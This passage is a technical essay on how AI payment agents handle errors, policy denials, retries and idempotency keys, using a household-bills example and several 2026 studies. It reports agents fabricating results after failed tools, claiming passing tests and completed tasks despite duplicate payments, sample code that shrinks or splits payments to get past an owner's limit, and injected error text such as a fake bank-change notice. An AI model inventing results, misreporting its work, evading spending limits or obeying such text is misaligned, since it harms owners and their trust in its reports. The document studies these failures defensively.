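Cobo offers a digital wallet that lets agents send money within limits the owner sets. Its developer guide, *Handle policy denial*, describes one of the more complete denial formats in a deployed product. Each denial has a `code`, a `reason` for people to read, `details` with the relevant values, and an optional `suggestion`. If an agent tries to send 500 when the limit is 100, the code is `TRANSFER_LIMIT_EXCEEDED`, the details contain both numbers, and the suggestion is to retry with 100 or less. Nine codes cover specific causes, including a frozen wallet, expired authority and a low balance, and a tenth covers any other rule. Judged by Mehan's questions, this format gives the cause and often what is at fault in typed fields, which none of the 21 audited failures did.

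Much of that structure is lost when Cobo returns the denial over MCP, because it arrives as text with the error flag set to false. A program that checks only the flag would treat the transfer as successful.

The guide's sample code has a more serious problem. After the refusal, it reads the limit from the details and immediately sends 100 instead of 500, without checking whether the owner wants the smaller transfer. The new transfer satisfies the policy, and it would be useful if the owner had asked the agent to move up to 500 in spare funds. But if the 500 was the price of something, the seller now has a fifth of the money and the owner may have received nothing.

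The TypeScript version is riskier still. It treats every 403 response the same way and sends 100 if the error contains no limit. Suppose the wallet held 300 and refused the transfer of 500 because the balance was too low. That error includes the balance but no limit, so the code would send 100, an amount that neither the owner nor the policy had specified. Another sample searches the suggestion text for a number when the details are missing, which RFC 9457 advises against. Cobo's sample handles daily and monthly totals more carefully, by notifying the owner and stopping.

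A series of permitted changes can defeat a limit, as the household example shows. The household's policy refuses the 600-euro bill because it is above 500 euros. An agent that followed Cobo's sample would reduce the payment to 500 euros, and the enforcement point would hold it for the owner's approval. The owner might well approve a 500-euro payment to a familiar company without knowing that the bill was for 600. The agent could then pay the remaining 100 euros on its own if the day's total allowed it. The company would have received 600 euros, although the policy forbids a payment of that size.

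An error may include a limit, but neither the agent nor the person who writes the error should treat it as permission to change the task. The enforcement point has a record of what the owner has forbidden, but no information about which of the remaining options the owner would want. An agent may correct the form of a request, for example by sending the number 80 instead of the text "80 euros". It may not change the payee, the amount, the invoice or the account that pays, unless the owner has agreed to that kind of change. An owner who is happy with part payments can give that permission in the policy.

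Other formats can also lead to such changes. Nottingham and colleagues suggest that a client with too little credit might transfer more money into the account, but that transfer is a second payment and needs its own permission. Google labels a declined card as recoverable and suggests trying another payment method, though an owner may have good reasons for keeping a purchase off a particular card. In UCP checkouts, the buyer normally completes the order on a trusted screen and can catch such a switch there, but the household's agent pays small bills without that screen.

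Denials should still be specific. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) treats a permission denial as something the agent can't fix, so the agent should stop calling and tell the user. The user will want to know which rule applied. In *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, a denial names the condition that failed while the policy stays fixed, and agents completed more tasks after these denials than after bare refusals. Some details are worth withholding, however. Nottingham and colleagues warn that error messages can help attackers. Cobo's denial for an unlisted contract includes the list of permitted ones, but a list of the household's approved payees would help someone forge a bill without helping to pay a plumber who isn't on it.

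### Four errors for the household

The household's payment server could use the five standard fields and add a few of its own:

- `outcome` identifies a fault, a denial, a pending approval or an unknown outcome.
- `effect` records whether money has moved, with `none` or `unknown` as its value.
- `repeat` gives the conditions for sending the request again.
- `account_owner_must_act` refers to the person whose money it is, to avoid the ambiguity in Cloudflare's field.
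- `reported_by` identifies the component that produced the error.

When the connection drops before the 80-euro electricity payment leaves, the server returns a **fault**:

```json
{
  "type": "https://pay.example/problems/bank-unreachable",
  "title": "No connection to the bank",
  "status": 503,
  "detail": "The connection dropped before the payment left.",
  "instance": "/errors/101",
  "outcome": "fault",
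  "effect": "none",
  "repeat": "same_request",
  "retry_after": 30,
  "account_owner_must_act": false,
  "reported_by": "payment-server"
}
```

The server can set `effect` to `none` only if it has confirmed that nothing was sent. If it can't confirm that, it has to report the outcome as unknown.

The 600-euro bill produces a **denial**. It contains the limit and points to the argument that broke it, but offers no replacement amount:

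```json
{
  "type": "https://pay.example/problems/amount-above-limit",
  "title": "Payment above the owner's limit",
  "status": 403,
  "detail": "The bill is for 600 EUR. The limit is 500 EUR.",
  "instance": "/errors/102",
  "outcome": "denial",
  "effect": "none",
  "repeat": "never",
  "field": "#/amount",
  "limit": { "amount": 500, "currency": "EUR" },
  "account_owner_must_act": true,
  "reported_by": "policy-check"
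}
```

The 220-euro boiler repair leads to a **pending approval**. The server returns status code 202, which means it has accepted the request but not finished it, so nothing has strictly gone wrong. RFC 9457 allows its fields with any status code, although they fit errors best.

```json
{
  "type": "https://pay.example/problems/approval-needed",
  "title": "Waiting for the owner",
  "status": 202,
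  "detail": "Payments above 100 EUR need the owner's approval.",
  "instance": "/errors/103",
  "outcome": "pending_approval",
  "effect": "none",
  "repeat": "never",
  "status_url": "/approvals/318",
  "account_owner_must_act": true,
  "reported_by": "policy-check"
}
```

If the 80-euro payment goes out and the bank doesn't answer, the result is an **unknown outcome**. The error includes the payment's idempotency key and an address where the client can look the payment up.

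```json
{
  "type": "https://pay.example/problems/no-answer-from-bank",
  "title": "No answer from the bank",
  "status": 504,
  "detail": "The payment left, but no reply arrived in time.",
  "instance": "/errors/104",
  "outcome": "unknown",
  "effect": "unknown",
  "repeat": "same_key_only",
  "idempotency_key": "electricity-2026-11",
  "status_url": "/payments/electricity-2026-11",
  "account_owner_must_act": false,
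  "reported_by": "payment-server"
}
```

When the payment server itself stops responding, the client has to create this last error. The Model Context Protocol assigns no code to a timeout inside the client's software, but it advises developers to make such local errors clearly distinguishable from server errors. Here, `reported_by` makes that distinction.

Over MCP, each object would go into `structuredContent`, with a copy in the text for the model and for older clients. The error flag should be true in all four cases, including pending approval, so that a client that reads only the flag doesn't record the boiler repair as paid. If the tool declares an output schema, the schema has to allow these objects too, because some clients may reject a result that doesn't match.

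### What the client does next

The client should make these decisions in ordinary code, before the model sees the error.

| What the client receives | Status of the bill | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `fault` with `same_request` | Unpaid | Wait, then resend the identical request, at most three times. After that, tell the owner. |
| `fault` with `after_correction` | Unpaid | Correct the format of the named field, keep the payee, amount and invoice, and submit the request to the policy check again. |
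| `denial` | Unpaid | Stop. Send the owner the bill and the reason. |
| `pending_approval` | Waiting | Check `status_url` from time to time. Do not submit the payment again. |
| `unknown`, or no reply at all | Perhaps paid | Look the payment up. Resend it only with the same idempotency key. |
| An unrecognised `type` or `outcome`, a missing field, or fields that contradict each other | Perhaps paid | Stop. Make no further payment for this bill and tell the owner. |

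The second row covers mistakes in the request itself, such as an amount sent as text. The last row makes the client fail closed, meaning that it blocks the action when it lacks the information to judge it. If the client doesn't recognise the error's `type`, it doesn't know what happened. Blocking the action in that case is compatible with RFC 9457, which says clients must ignore extensions they don't recognise, because that rule covers extra fields, which are usually harmless to skip. A service that introduces a new restriction has to give the error a new `type`, because older clients would skip a restriction that appeared only in a new field.

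In March 2026, Cloudflare renamed the `http_status` field in its Markdown errors to `status` and warned developers to update their software. A client that still looked for the old name would find no value. If it treated a missing value as permission to continue, it could make the same payment twice.

Mehan built a small client on the same principle. It checks the form of an error, then whether the code, the target and the claims about retrying are consistent, and stops if anything is malformed or unfamiliar. It chose the intended response for all 21 failures after Mehan added structured codes to them, and the test suite requires it to stop on 17 faulty or unsafe inputs. This shows that such a client can work with errors its own author designed. Mehan didn't test it with independently written or hostile servers. A server can send false information about whether a payment took effect, so the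 client must compare the error with its own records, such as whether it ever sent the request.

A client that stopped after every error would have done no harm in any of Mehan's 21 cases, but it would have completed none of the tasks. For the household, an unnecessary stop delays a bill until the owner looks at it, and perhaps leads to a late fee. That is usually easier for the owner to bear than a duplicate payment that the company takes weeks to return. But if new codes appear often and each one stops the agent, the owner will receive many trivial alerts and may stop reading them. A service should therefore add codes sparingly and announce them before it uses them.

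## What agents do after an error or a refusal

When the enforcement point refuses the 600-euro bill, the household's client stops work on it and alerts the owner, but the model still has other bills to pay and a report to write. Its next action depends partly on what it reads about the refusal. Many other systems have no client code to sort errors, so the model alone chooses whether to repeat a failed call, change it or give up.

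### How an error reaches the model

A model receives errors the same way it receives other tool results, as text in the conversation. The client runs the tool call, adds the result as a tool message (a type of entry reserved for tool output), and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The failure is a few lines of text near the end. The model may then repeat the call, correct it, call another tool or answer the user.

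The error message is only one influence on what a model writes next. The conversation also contains the exact text of the failed call, and models tend to copy text that is already there. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this tendency in six very small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate actions, the failed call had a probability of 6% before the attempt and 54% after the model had read the error message. Most of the increase remained when Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement. The wording of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect.

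Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then received the same conversation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of the failure worked better and removed 76% of the effect. The surrounding software can write this description from its own records.

Larger models are less prone to this kind of copying. *Same Error, Different Recovery* applied the same measure to models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. On average, a recorded failure made the failed call less likely, but it made the call more likely in about 12% of test items.

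### The same error in different places

The main experiments in *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers kept the content of an error fixed and changed where it appeared. In the first experiment, each model worked through 60 scenarios with tools that only look things up, such as flight times or parcels. The correct response was to repeat the call after a temporary failure, make the corrected call after an error that named a correction, and stop and tell the user after a refusal.

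The error either stayed in the tool message or moved into a note at the end of the user's request, in which case the researchers deleted the failed call. Each version came with and without one sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should succeed. Two of the models reacted very differently:

| Where the error appeared | Qwen3-8B repeats after a temporary failure | Qwen3-8B stops after a refusal | Llama-3.1-8B repeats after a temporary failure | Llama-3.1-8B stops after a refusal |
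|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool message | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Tool message, with guidance | 8% | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| Note, failed call deleted | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Note with guidance, failed call deleted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B gave up after every temporary failure when the error was in the tool message, and retried every time when the error was moved out of it. Four of the other five models in the first round showed a weaker version of the same pattern. But without guidance, moving the error also led Qwen3-8B to keep making calls after 40% of refusals.

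Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever stopped. It did not stop in any of 60 attempts even with the added instruction "Do not call any tool again." When the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 attempts. They don't claim to know why. One plausible reason is that training leads models to treat a user message as something new to respond to and a tool message as material for the current task, but the experiment can't confirm this.

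The second experiment tested that arrangement more widely, keeping the failed call and putting the note and guidance in a later user message. Llama-3.3-70B then stopped after every refusal, compared with 2% of refusals when the researchers deleted the failed call. At 30 points taken from real coding sessions, the arrangement raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points over leaving the error in the tool message, but the two models tested there still reached only 56% and 58%. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the failed call deleted.

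### Results on whole tasks

A better next step doesn't always lead to a better result, so the researchers also tested the new arrangement on ToolMaze, a set of tasks with deliberately broken tools. They first built it into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, so that agents could use it without being modified. On tasks with explicit errors, the pass rate rose by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those of 32 to 70 billion.

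For the smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from temporary failures, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. The larger models also gained on permanent failures, but ToolMaze counts those runs as passes when the model stops at the broken tool, so a pass there doesn't mean the agent completed the user's task.

The arrangement made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, where scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Loud/Quiet scores the final state after a long series of steps, and one corrected step may not change that state.

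The engine also had to infer the kind of failure from the error's wording. It attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and none to about two thirds. A client given the exact kind of every failure scored 16.8 and 18.5 points higher than the engine, even though it put its guidance in the tool message, where guidance had been less effective. This supports labelling errors where they arise, with fields such as the household's `outcome`. However, the client's labels were always correct because the researchers had planted the faults themselves, whereas a real payment server will sometimes label a failure wrongly.

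### Invented results

Some agents respond to a failure by making up the missing result. In a test within the same study, a coding agent had to fetch data, write a result file and check it on six small projects, once with each of two models. In one condition, the data service refused every request because the agent had no access token. With the new arrangement, the agent made one request, wrote no file and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the arrangement, it still wrote a result file, despite having received no data, in two of six runs with the smaller model and three of six with the larger one. In one of these runs, the agent's final message said that the tests had passed. Six projects and one agent are too few to estimate how often this happens.

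Partial data may be more dangerous than an outright refusal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) compared realistic faults, such as denied permissions, locked databases and truncated query results. Faults that returned partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of cases, while agents mostly reported hard denials honestly. The coding test may have gone worse because its task required a file. In the household's case, if the bank returns only the last ten payments and doesn't mark the list as incomplete, the agent may conclude that an older bill is unpaid and pay it again.

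Stronger models can also ignore a refusal because they answer from memory. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the answers to several hundred questions from a search index. The search tool then returned a short statement that it had found nothing reliable. Two Qwen3 models declined to answer 97% of these questions on average, up from 23% when the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only about 3% because they relied on memory, and they were right on 39% of the questions. Search-R1, a model trained to search, almost never declined. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

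A model can usefully draw on its training data for general knowledge, but that data doesn't show whether a bank executed this month's electricity payment. The household's client should therefore take a bill's status only from the bank's records, never from the model's summary.

The wording of the refusal mattered for some models. On one of the two question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 25% of the unanswerable questions after a bare code, 34% after an explanation, and 70% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, an instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) worked better than any refusal from the tool, but it raised the rate to only 17%.

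### Information that helps a model recover

Structured fields are essential for client code, but a model can use the same information in prose. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two models plan moves in 50 simple text adventure games. A checker rejected any plan with an invalid command, and the model had at most four attempts. The researchers varied what the checker returned:

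| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The bare error | 14 | 8 |
| The position and text of the invalid command, in JSON | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus valid commands at that point, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus valid commands at that point, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of valid commands. JSON made almost no difference to the number of games solved, though the models needed somewhat fewer attempts with it. Trying any valid command in a game is harmless, but trying any permitted payment amount is not.

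Large commercial models also depend on specific advice. Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 series, on 24 rate-limit errors. With the advice "Wait before retrying.", the models recovered in 6% of trials on average, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, recovered in 11%. When the advice specified a wait of a few seconds and the tool to call again, the average rose to 88%. A model can't pause between messages by itself, which may be why so many trials ended after the vaguer advice. The household avoids this problem because its client does the waiting.

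### Refusals that give a reason

Explaining a denial can help an agent return to permitted work. *MetaPermit* tested this on 70 cases in which hostile text tried to divert an agent from its user's task. After blocking a call, the system returned a structured reason giving the condition that had failed, a generic refusal, or no explanation. The agent completed the user's task in 50% of runs with a structured reason, 32.5% with a generic refusal and 34.9% with no explanation. It triggered at least one more denial in 56%, 70% and 77% of runs, respectively.

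These percentages count only runs in which a denial occurred. The generic figure is 13 recoveries in 40 runs, so chance could explain much of the difference. No attack succeeded in the runs that included reasons, so the reasons didn't help the attackers.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *LEANGUARD*. They built a system that checks each tool call against a formal policy, then ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. In one set of runs, a denial message stated only that the call had not run. In the other, it also identified the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

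With this feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents recovered 48 denied actions, up from 34, by meeting the missing requirement and then carrying out the action. This raised the share of distinct denied actions that were recovered from 5.5% to 9.1%. Agents repeated the identical call and were denied again after 30% of bare denials, compared with 22% of explained ones.

Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9% when denials came with explanations, a difference that chance could explain. The largest model did worse with explanations (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%). But in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare denials, it was never denied anything in the run with explanations, so the explanations can't have caused those 35 failures.

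A recovery rate of 9.1% looks poor until one considers what the agents were trying to do. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by the change that would have made the action acceptable:

| What was missing | Denials |
|---|---|
| A different tool, often because only the customer could use the one called | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
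| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action had already happened | 191 |
| Nothing, because policy ruled the action out | 153 |

In the last two groups, 344 denials in all, the agent should have stopped. A denial is therefore more useful if it shows whether any legitimate next step exists, as the household's 600-euro denial does.

The researchers also wrote a program that searches for a similar, permitted call. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls with unacceptable values. For 64 of these, the correction was to send a refund to the order's original payment method. A shop can safely make this correction if its rules require refunds to go to that method. The researchers ran the program after the experiment, so no agent received its suggestions.

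### When helpful errors do harm

Models act on the guidance they receive with an error, so wrong guidance can mislead them. The inference engine gave the wrong kind of guidance for 11.6% of the ToolMaze errors it annotated, because it misclassified permanent failures as temporary. A model that follows this guidance will keep repeating a call that can't succeed.

Even reasonable advice to retry can lead to a duplicate payment if the first request timed out. *Same Error, Different Recovery* didn't measure this risk, but it recommends limiting retry guidance to calls that are safe to repeat.

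Some error text also comes from outsiders. Suppose a supplier's portal returns an error with a notice that the supplier has changed banks and a new account number. The notice might be genuine, or an attacker might have written it. The arrangement that improved recovery copies the error text into a user message, where models tend to give instructions more weight. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this, but they didn't test such attacks.

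*MetaPermit* and LeanGuard both treat text from tools as untrusted. In LeanGuard, for example, a note in a tool result claiming that the customer has approved a purchase doesn't count as approval. The household needs the same rule for errors, which may explain why a payment failed but can't add a payee to the owner's list or change an account number.

### Rules for the household's agent

The client should distinguish faults from denials both in its own code and in what it sends to the model. The client handles faults itself, so it needs to tell the model only that the payment is still in progress. After a denial, it should tell the model which rule was broken, so that the model can explain the problem to the owner and move on to the next bill. An agent may pursue a refused result by another route, so a denial should block the result as well as the call. The enforcement point should record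 the denial against the invoice so that it also applies to later requests.

Retries need a fixed limit. In a 15-game subset of Ray and Goyal's experiment, raising the limit from four attempts to eight solved no additional games when the models received only the bare error. With the list of valid commands, one model solved one more game and the other solved two more. Retrying is worthwhile mainly when the agent has new information or the service has recovered from a temporary fault.

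One component should count all the attempts to pay a bill, because retries in separate components multiply. The household's client can send a payment request up to four times, counting the original. Google's Agent Development Kit offers a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. If the plugin repeated the whole tool call three times, making four calls of four requests each, the bank could receive 16 requests for one bill.

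The retry limit also has to be in code, because a written rule leaves the decision to the model. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, sent the same scripted requests to a setup that only displayed a retry policy and to one that enforced it. The display-only setup let through six requests that broke the policy, while the enforcing setup let through none. The test used one simulated task and no AI model, so it shows that the enforcement works, but not how often a model would break the rule.

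Irrelevant details in a prompt can also change how a model handles retries. In a pilot for *RetryBench* (2026), which tests retry handling in GPT models, a model called Luna recovered correctly in 18 of 20 runs, but failed in all 20 when the prompt also included an extra, invalid key. An earlier round of the work found that models chose to retry less often when that option was listed first. The tests were run with the models' reasoning switched off, but they still give a good reason to let the client keep the idempotency key and decide when to use it.

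Finally, the client should write the note that the model reads. It can build the note from checked fields, such as the outcome, amount and limit, and leave out any free text from the supplier or the bank. If the model needs that text to explain a problem to the owner, the client can leave it in the tool message, marked as coming from outside. For the 600-euro bill, the client would write that the payment exceeds the 500-euro limit, no money has moved, and the owner now has the bill. The note would keep the position that helped models in the delivery experiments without giving an outsider's words the weight of a user's request. This approach is untested because the notes in those experiments included the original error text.

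## Retrying when nobody knows whether the action happened

The household's agent sends the 80-euro electricity payment, waits 30 seconds and receives no answer. The payment now has an unknown outcome, and any of these things may have happened:

- The request never reached the bank, so no money has moved or will move.
- The bank paid, but its reply went missing.
- The request is sitting in a queue, and the bank will execute it later.
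- The network delivered the request twice, and the bank paid both times.
- If the agent sent several bills as one batch, the bank may have paid some of them and then stopped.

A timeout shows only that the client stopped waiting, so it looks the same in every case. The bank statement may not help either, because a payment can be missing if the bank never received the request, has not executed it yet, or takes a few minutes to list new payments. Double delivery can be even harder to notice, since the client may receive an ordinary success message.

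The right response therefore has to work without knowledge of what happened. *RetryBench* compares the possible actions across three situations in which a lookup finds nothing. For the electricity bill, they would end like this:

| What the client does | The bank never executed it | It is still in progress | The bank paid, but the statement lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends with the same idempotency key | 1 payment | 1 payment | 1 payment |
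| Resends with a new key or none | 1 payment | 2 payments | 2 payments |
| Waits, or leaves the matter open | 0 payments | 1 payment | 1 payment |
| Marks the bill as paid | 0 payments | 1 payment | 1 payment |

*RetryBench* accepts a retry if the service guarantees that repeating the request with the same key has no further effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the original attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. An empty statement is not such evidence. By this standard, a client that resends without a key has made a mistake even if it happens not to create a duplicate.

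### How often agents repeat a write

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures what agents do in these situations using LIMBO, a simulation of six services for billing, email, social media posts, support tickets, a database and software deployment. An agent receives an ordinary task, such as charging three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team. LIMBO then disrupts one of the agent's writes with one of twelve types of fault. A hidden ledger records every effect, including those the agent later reverses.

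Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal harness and three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The harness made almost no difference to the number of duplicates.

When a write took effect but timed out because the reply was lost, six frontier models repeated the write in 0.5% of episodes. They nearly always checked for the effect of the first attempt before trying again. When the timed-out request was still in progress, that check found nothing, so the models sent the write again, and 56% of episodes ended with a duplicate.

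Double delivery produced duplicates in 74% of episodes. The rate was 74% or 75% for eight of the nine models, including the strongest and some of the weakest, because the service reported success and the agent had no reason to check. This rate mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes lacked protection against repetition.

LIMBO caused these faults deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often real payments go wrong. The tasks also ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress. An owner who asks an agent to pay the bills without adding such an instruction may therefore be more likely to get duplicate payments.

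The agents rarely flagged their own duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes that contained one, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. The household's client should therefore compare the bank statement with the bills every day and alert the owner if two payments carry the same invoice number.

### Why checking first can still lead to two payments

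Li proves that checking before a retry cannot guarantee a single execution if the first request may still arrive at an unknown later time. The proof compares two cases that look identical to the client. In both, the payment request times out at time 0, and the bank does not accept idempotency keys. The bank never executes the request in the first case, because it was lost, but executes it after a delay δ in the second. New payments take a time λ to appear in the bank's records.

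A client that always gets the bill paid within some time T when the original request is lost must resend the payment before T. If δ is longer than T + λ, the bank's records look the same up to the moment of resending whether the original is lost or still on its way. The client has no other information, so it resends in both cases. If the original was only delayed, it then arrives and the bank pays twice.

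For example, a client might resend a payment request after the account statement has shown no payment for ten minutes. If the original request arrives after eleven minutes, the electricity company receives both payments, 160 euros in total. Waiting an hour before resending can still cause a double payment if the original request takes longer than an hour. If the client never resends, a lost request leaves the bill unpaid.

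The proof fails if the bank guarantees a maximum delay, Δ. The client can then wait for Δ + λ, look at the records once and resend safely if the payment isn't there. Few services publish such a limit. Li tested what happens when a client has to assume one, using four models and two kinds of delay:

| Recovery method | Single execution, delay always 90 seconds | Single execution, delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per task with the variable delay |
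|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| A key available on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

When the delay was short and predictable, waiting was more reliable than using idempotency keys, because agents didn't always use the keys correctly, but when the delay varied, even an hour's wait was less reliable. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait fails for requests that take longer than the wait.

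Agents that waited on their own initiative often measured the wait from the wrong event. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a request still in progress created a duplicate. Nearly all were using records with a documented lag, and they counted that lag from the error. But the lag starts only when the service executes the write, which hadn't happened yet.

Records that lag can lead to more duplicates than having no records. Frontier models duplicated 31% of unprotected writes when the records lagged and 28% when they were up to date, but only 13% when they had no records to check. Without records, they asked a human operator in 87% of episodes. LIMBO's operator could always see what had happened, so asking looks better there than it would be in the household, where the owner sees the same lagging statement as the agent and may have to phone the bank.

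Telling a model that its writes will be checked can also make it less cautious. Li tested a software layer that told the model it would verify any write before repeating it. With this layer, when a request was still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The household's client should tell the model that the outcome is unknown, without suggesting that a lookup will settle it.

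### Why an idempotency key works

Li's other proposition concerns a service that executes each idempotency key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The client resends the write with the same key until the service acknowledges it, so at least one copy takes effect. No more than one can, because every copy carries that key, including any delayed in a queue or duplicated by the network. The write therefore executes exactly once in all five situations, and the client doesn't need to determine which one occurred.

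In LIMBO's normal setup, only two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accept one. Li then made keys available on every write and changed nothing else. For four models, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%:

| Fault | Duplicates with keys on a few writes | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| The write ran, but the reply went missing | 9% | 4% |
| The write ran, but the service returned a server error | 21% | 6% |
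| The request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached keys in 98% of these episodes without a special instruction. The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. When a request was still in progress, none of the 432 retries that reused its original key created a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries created a duplicate. In the last two retries, the agent made up a new key, and both created duplicates.

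A key also does nothing if the service ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 workflows in which the reply to a write went missing and the software around the model automatically resent failed calls. With two small Llama models, 53% of runs ended in a duplicate. Attaching keys lowered this only to 45%, because three of the 12 services honoured them. Duplicates disappeared for those three, which included a wire transfer and a subscription charge. In a later test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, every service honoured keys and there were no duplicates. The agents recovered in 97% of the runs they could complete without a fault, up from 33%.

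The high duplicate rates in *UndoBench* come from blind automatic retries. In LIMBO, where the model usually decided whether to retry, adding the same kind of automatic retry cut the share of episodes with exactly one execution from 72% to 50%. Many software libraries retry this way by default without notifying the model. A developer who connects a payment agent should turn these retries off or make them reuse the same idempotency key.

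### The electricity payment with and without a key

Suppose the client sends the 80 euros at 10:00:00 and the request gets stuck in a queue. The client stops waiting at 10:00:30, finds no payment on the statement, and sends the request again. The bank executes this copy at once. At 10:01:30 the original leaves the queue. Without an idempotency key, the bank can't tell that both requests are for the same payment, so it pays another 80 euros. The client has already marked the bill as paid and stopped checking the statement.

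If both requests carry the key `electricity-2026-11`, the bank executes the copy and saves the key with the result. When the original arrives later, the bank finds the key, returns the saved result and moves no money. If the original is already being processed when the copy arrives, the bank can reply that a request with this key is in progress, and the client waits and retries with the same key.

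The client has to create the key and write it to disk before the first attempt. If it created the key only after the timeout, the original request, which might still arrive, would carry no key. If it kept the key only in memory, it could lose the key in a crash and create another for the same bill. As the *RetryBench* pilot suggested, the key should also be kept out of the model's control. In the main study, relabelling the extra, invalid key from "Alternative key string" to "Candidate recovery key" cut Luna's correct choices from 39 to 10 out of 40, though two other GPT models chose correctly every time.

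Suppose a corrected bill for 85 euros arrives after the timeout, and the agent resends the payment with the old key and the new amount. A careful bank compares the new request with the original and rejects it. The client must not then create a new key and try again, because the 80-euro payment may still go through and the company would receive 165 euros. It first has to find out what happened to the 80-euro payment. If that payment failed for good, the client can submit 85 euros under a new key, subject to the policy. If it went through, 5 euros are still due, and the owner can decide how to pay them.

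Some banks check only the key and don't compare the requests. They may return the saved result for 80 euros, and a client that ignores the amount in that result would record the 85-euro bill as fully paid.

Deriving the key automatically from the arguments also has a weakness. *UndoBench* calculates keys from the task, the tool and the arguments, so two identical calls within a task count as one action. That is right for a retry, but wrong if the owner wants to pay the same school 20 euros for each of two nephews. An invoice number or a separate entry for each intended payment distinguishes the two payments.

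### Keys in current services

Payment companies have offered idempotency keys for years under various names. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that clients send the key in a common header called `Idempotency-Key`. Stripe and Adyen already use that name, while PayPal uses `PayPal-Request-Id` and the Spanish bank BBVA uses `X-Unique-Transaction-ID`. The draft isn't a finished standard, and this version expired in April 2026.

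Under the draft, a service should react to a repeated key as follows:

- If the original request has finished, it returns the saved result, whether that was a success or an error.
- If the original is still running, it returns status code 409.
- If the request has changed, it returns status code 422.

To detect a change, a service needs a fingerprint of the original request, but the draft makes fingerprints optional. Services must publish their rules, including how long a key lasts. A client that hasn't read those rules can't assume the service honours the header.

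Jena and Dalal also warn that an attacker could guess simple keys and retrieve other customers' results. They recommend random keys and advise services to look up each key together with something that identifies the client. The household's `electricity-2026-11` is easy to read but easy to guess, so a real client should use a random key and store it next to the invoice number.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only while the service stores the key. In the first version of its API, the payments company Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may delete them afterwards. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that a deleted key counts as new, so a late retry can charge the customer again. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers not to retry after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one. Instead, they should look up the payment, read the event messages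 that Stripe sends to their server, and contact support if the outcome is still unclear.

Stripe's handling of server errors also does not meet the conditions in Li's proof. A 500 error means the charge may or may not have gone through. Stripe saves that error and returns it for every retry with the same key, even if its own repair work later completes the charge. The key still prevents a second charge, but resending never reveals the outcome, so a client that retries until it gets a success would never finish. The second version of Stripe's interface instead tries to complete the failed work when the client retries, and its keys protect against duplicates for 30 days. Some other providers save only successful results and attempt the payment again after an error, which is another reason to read a provider's rules before relying on a key.

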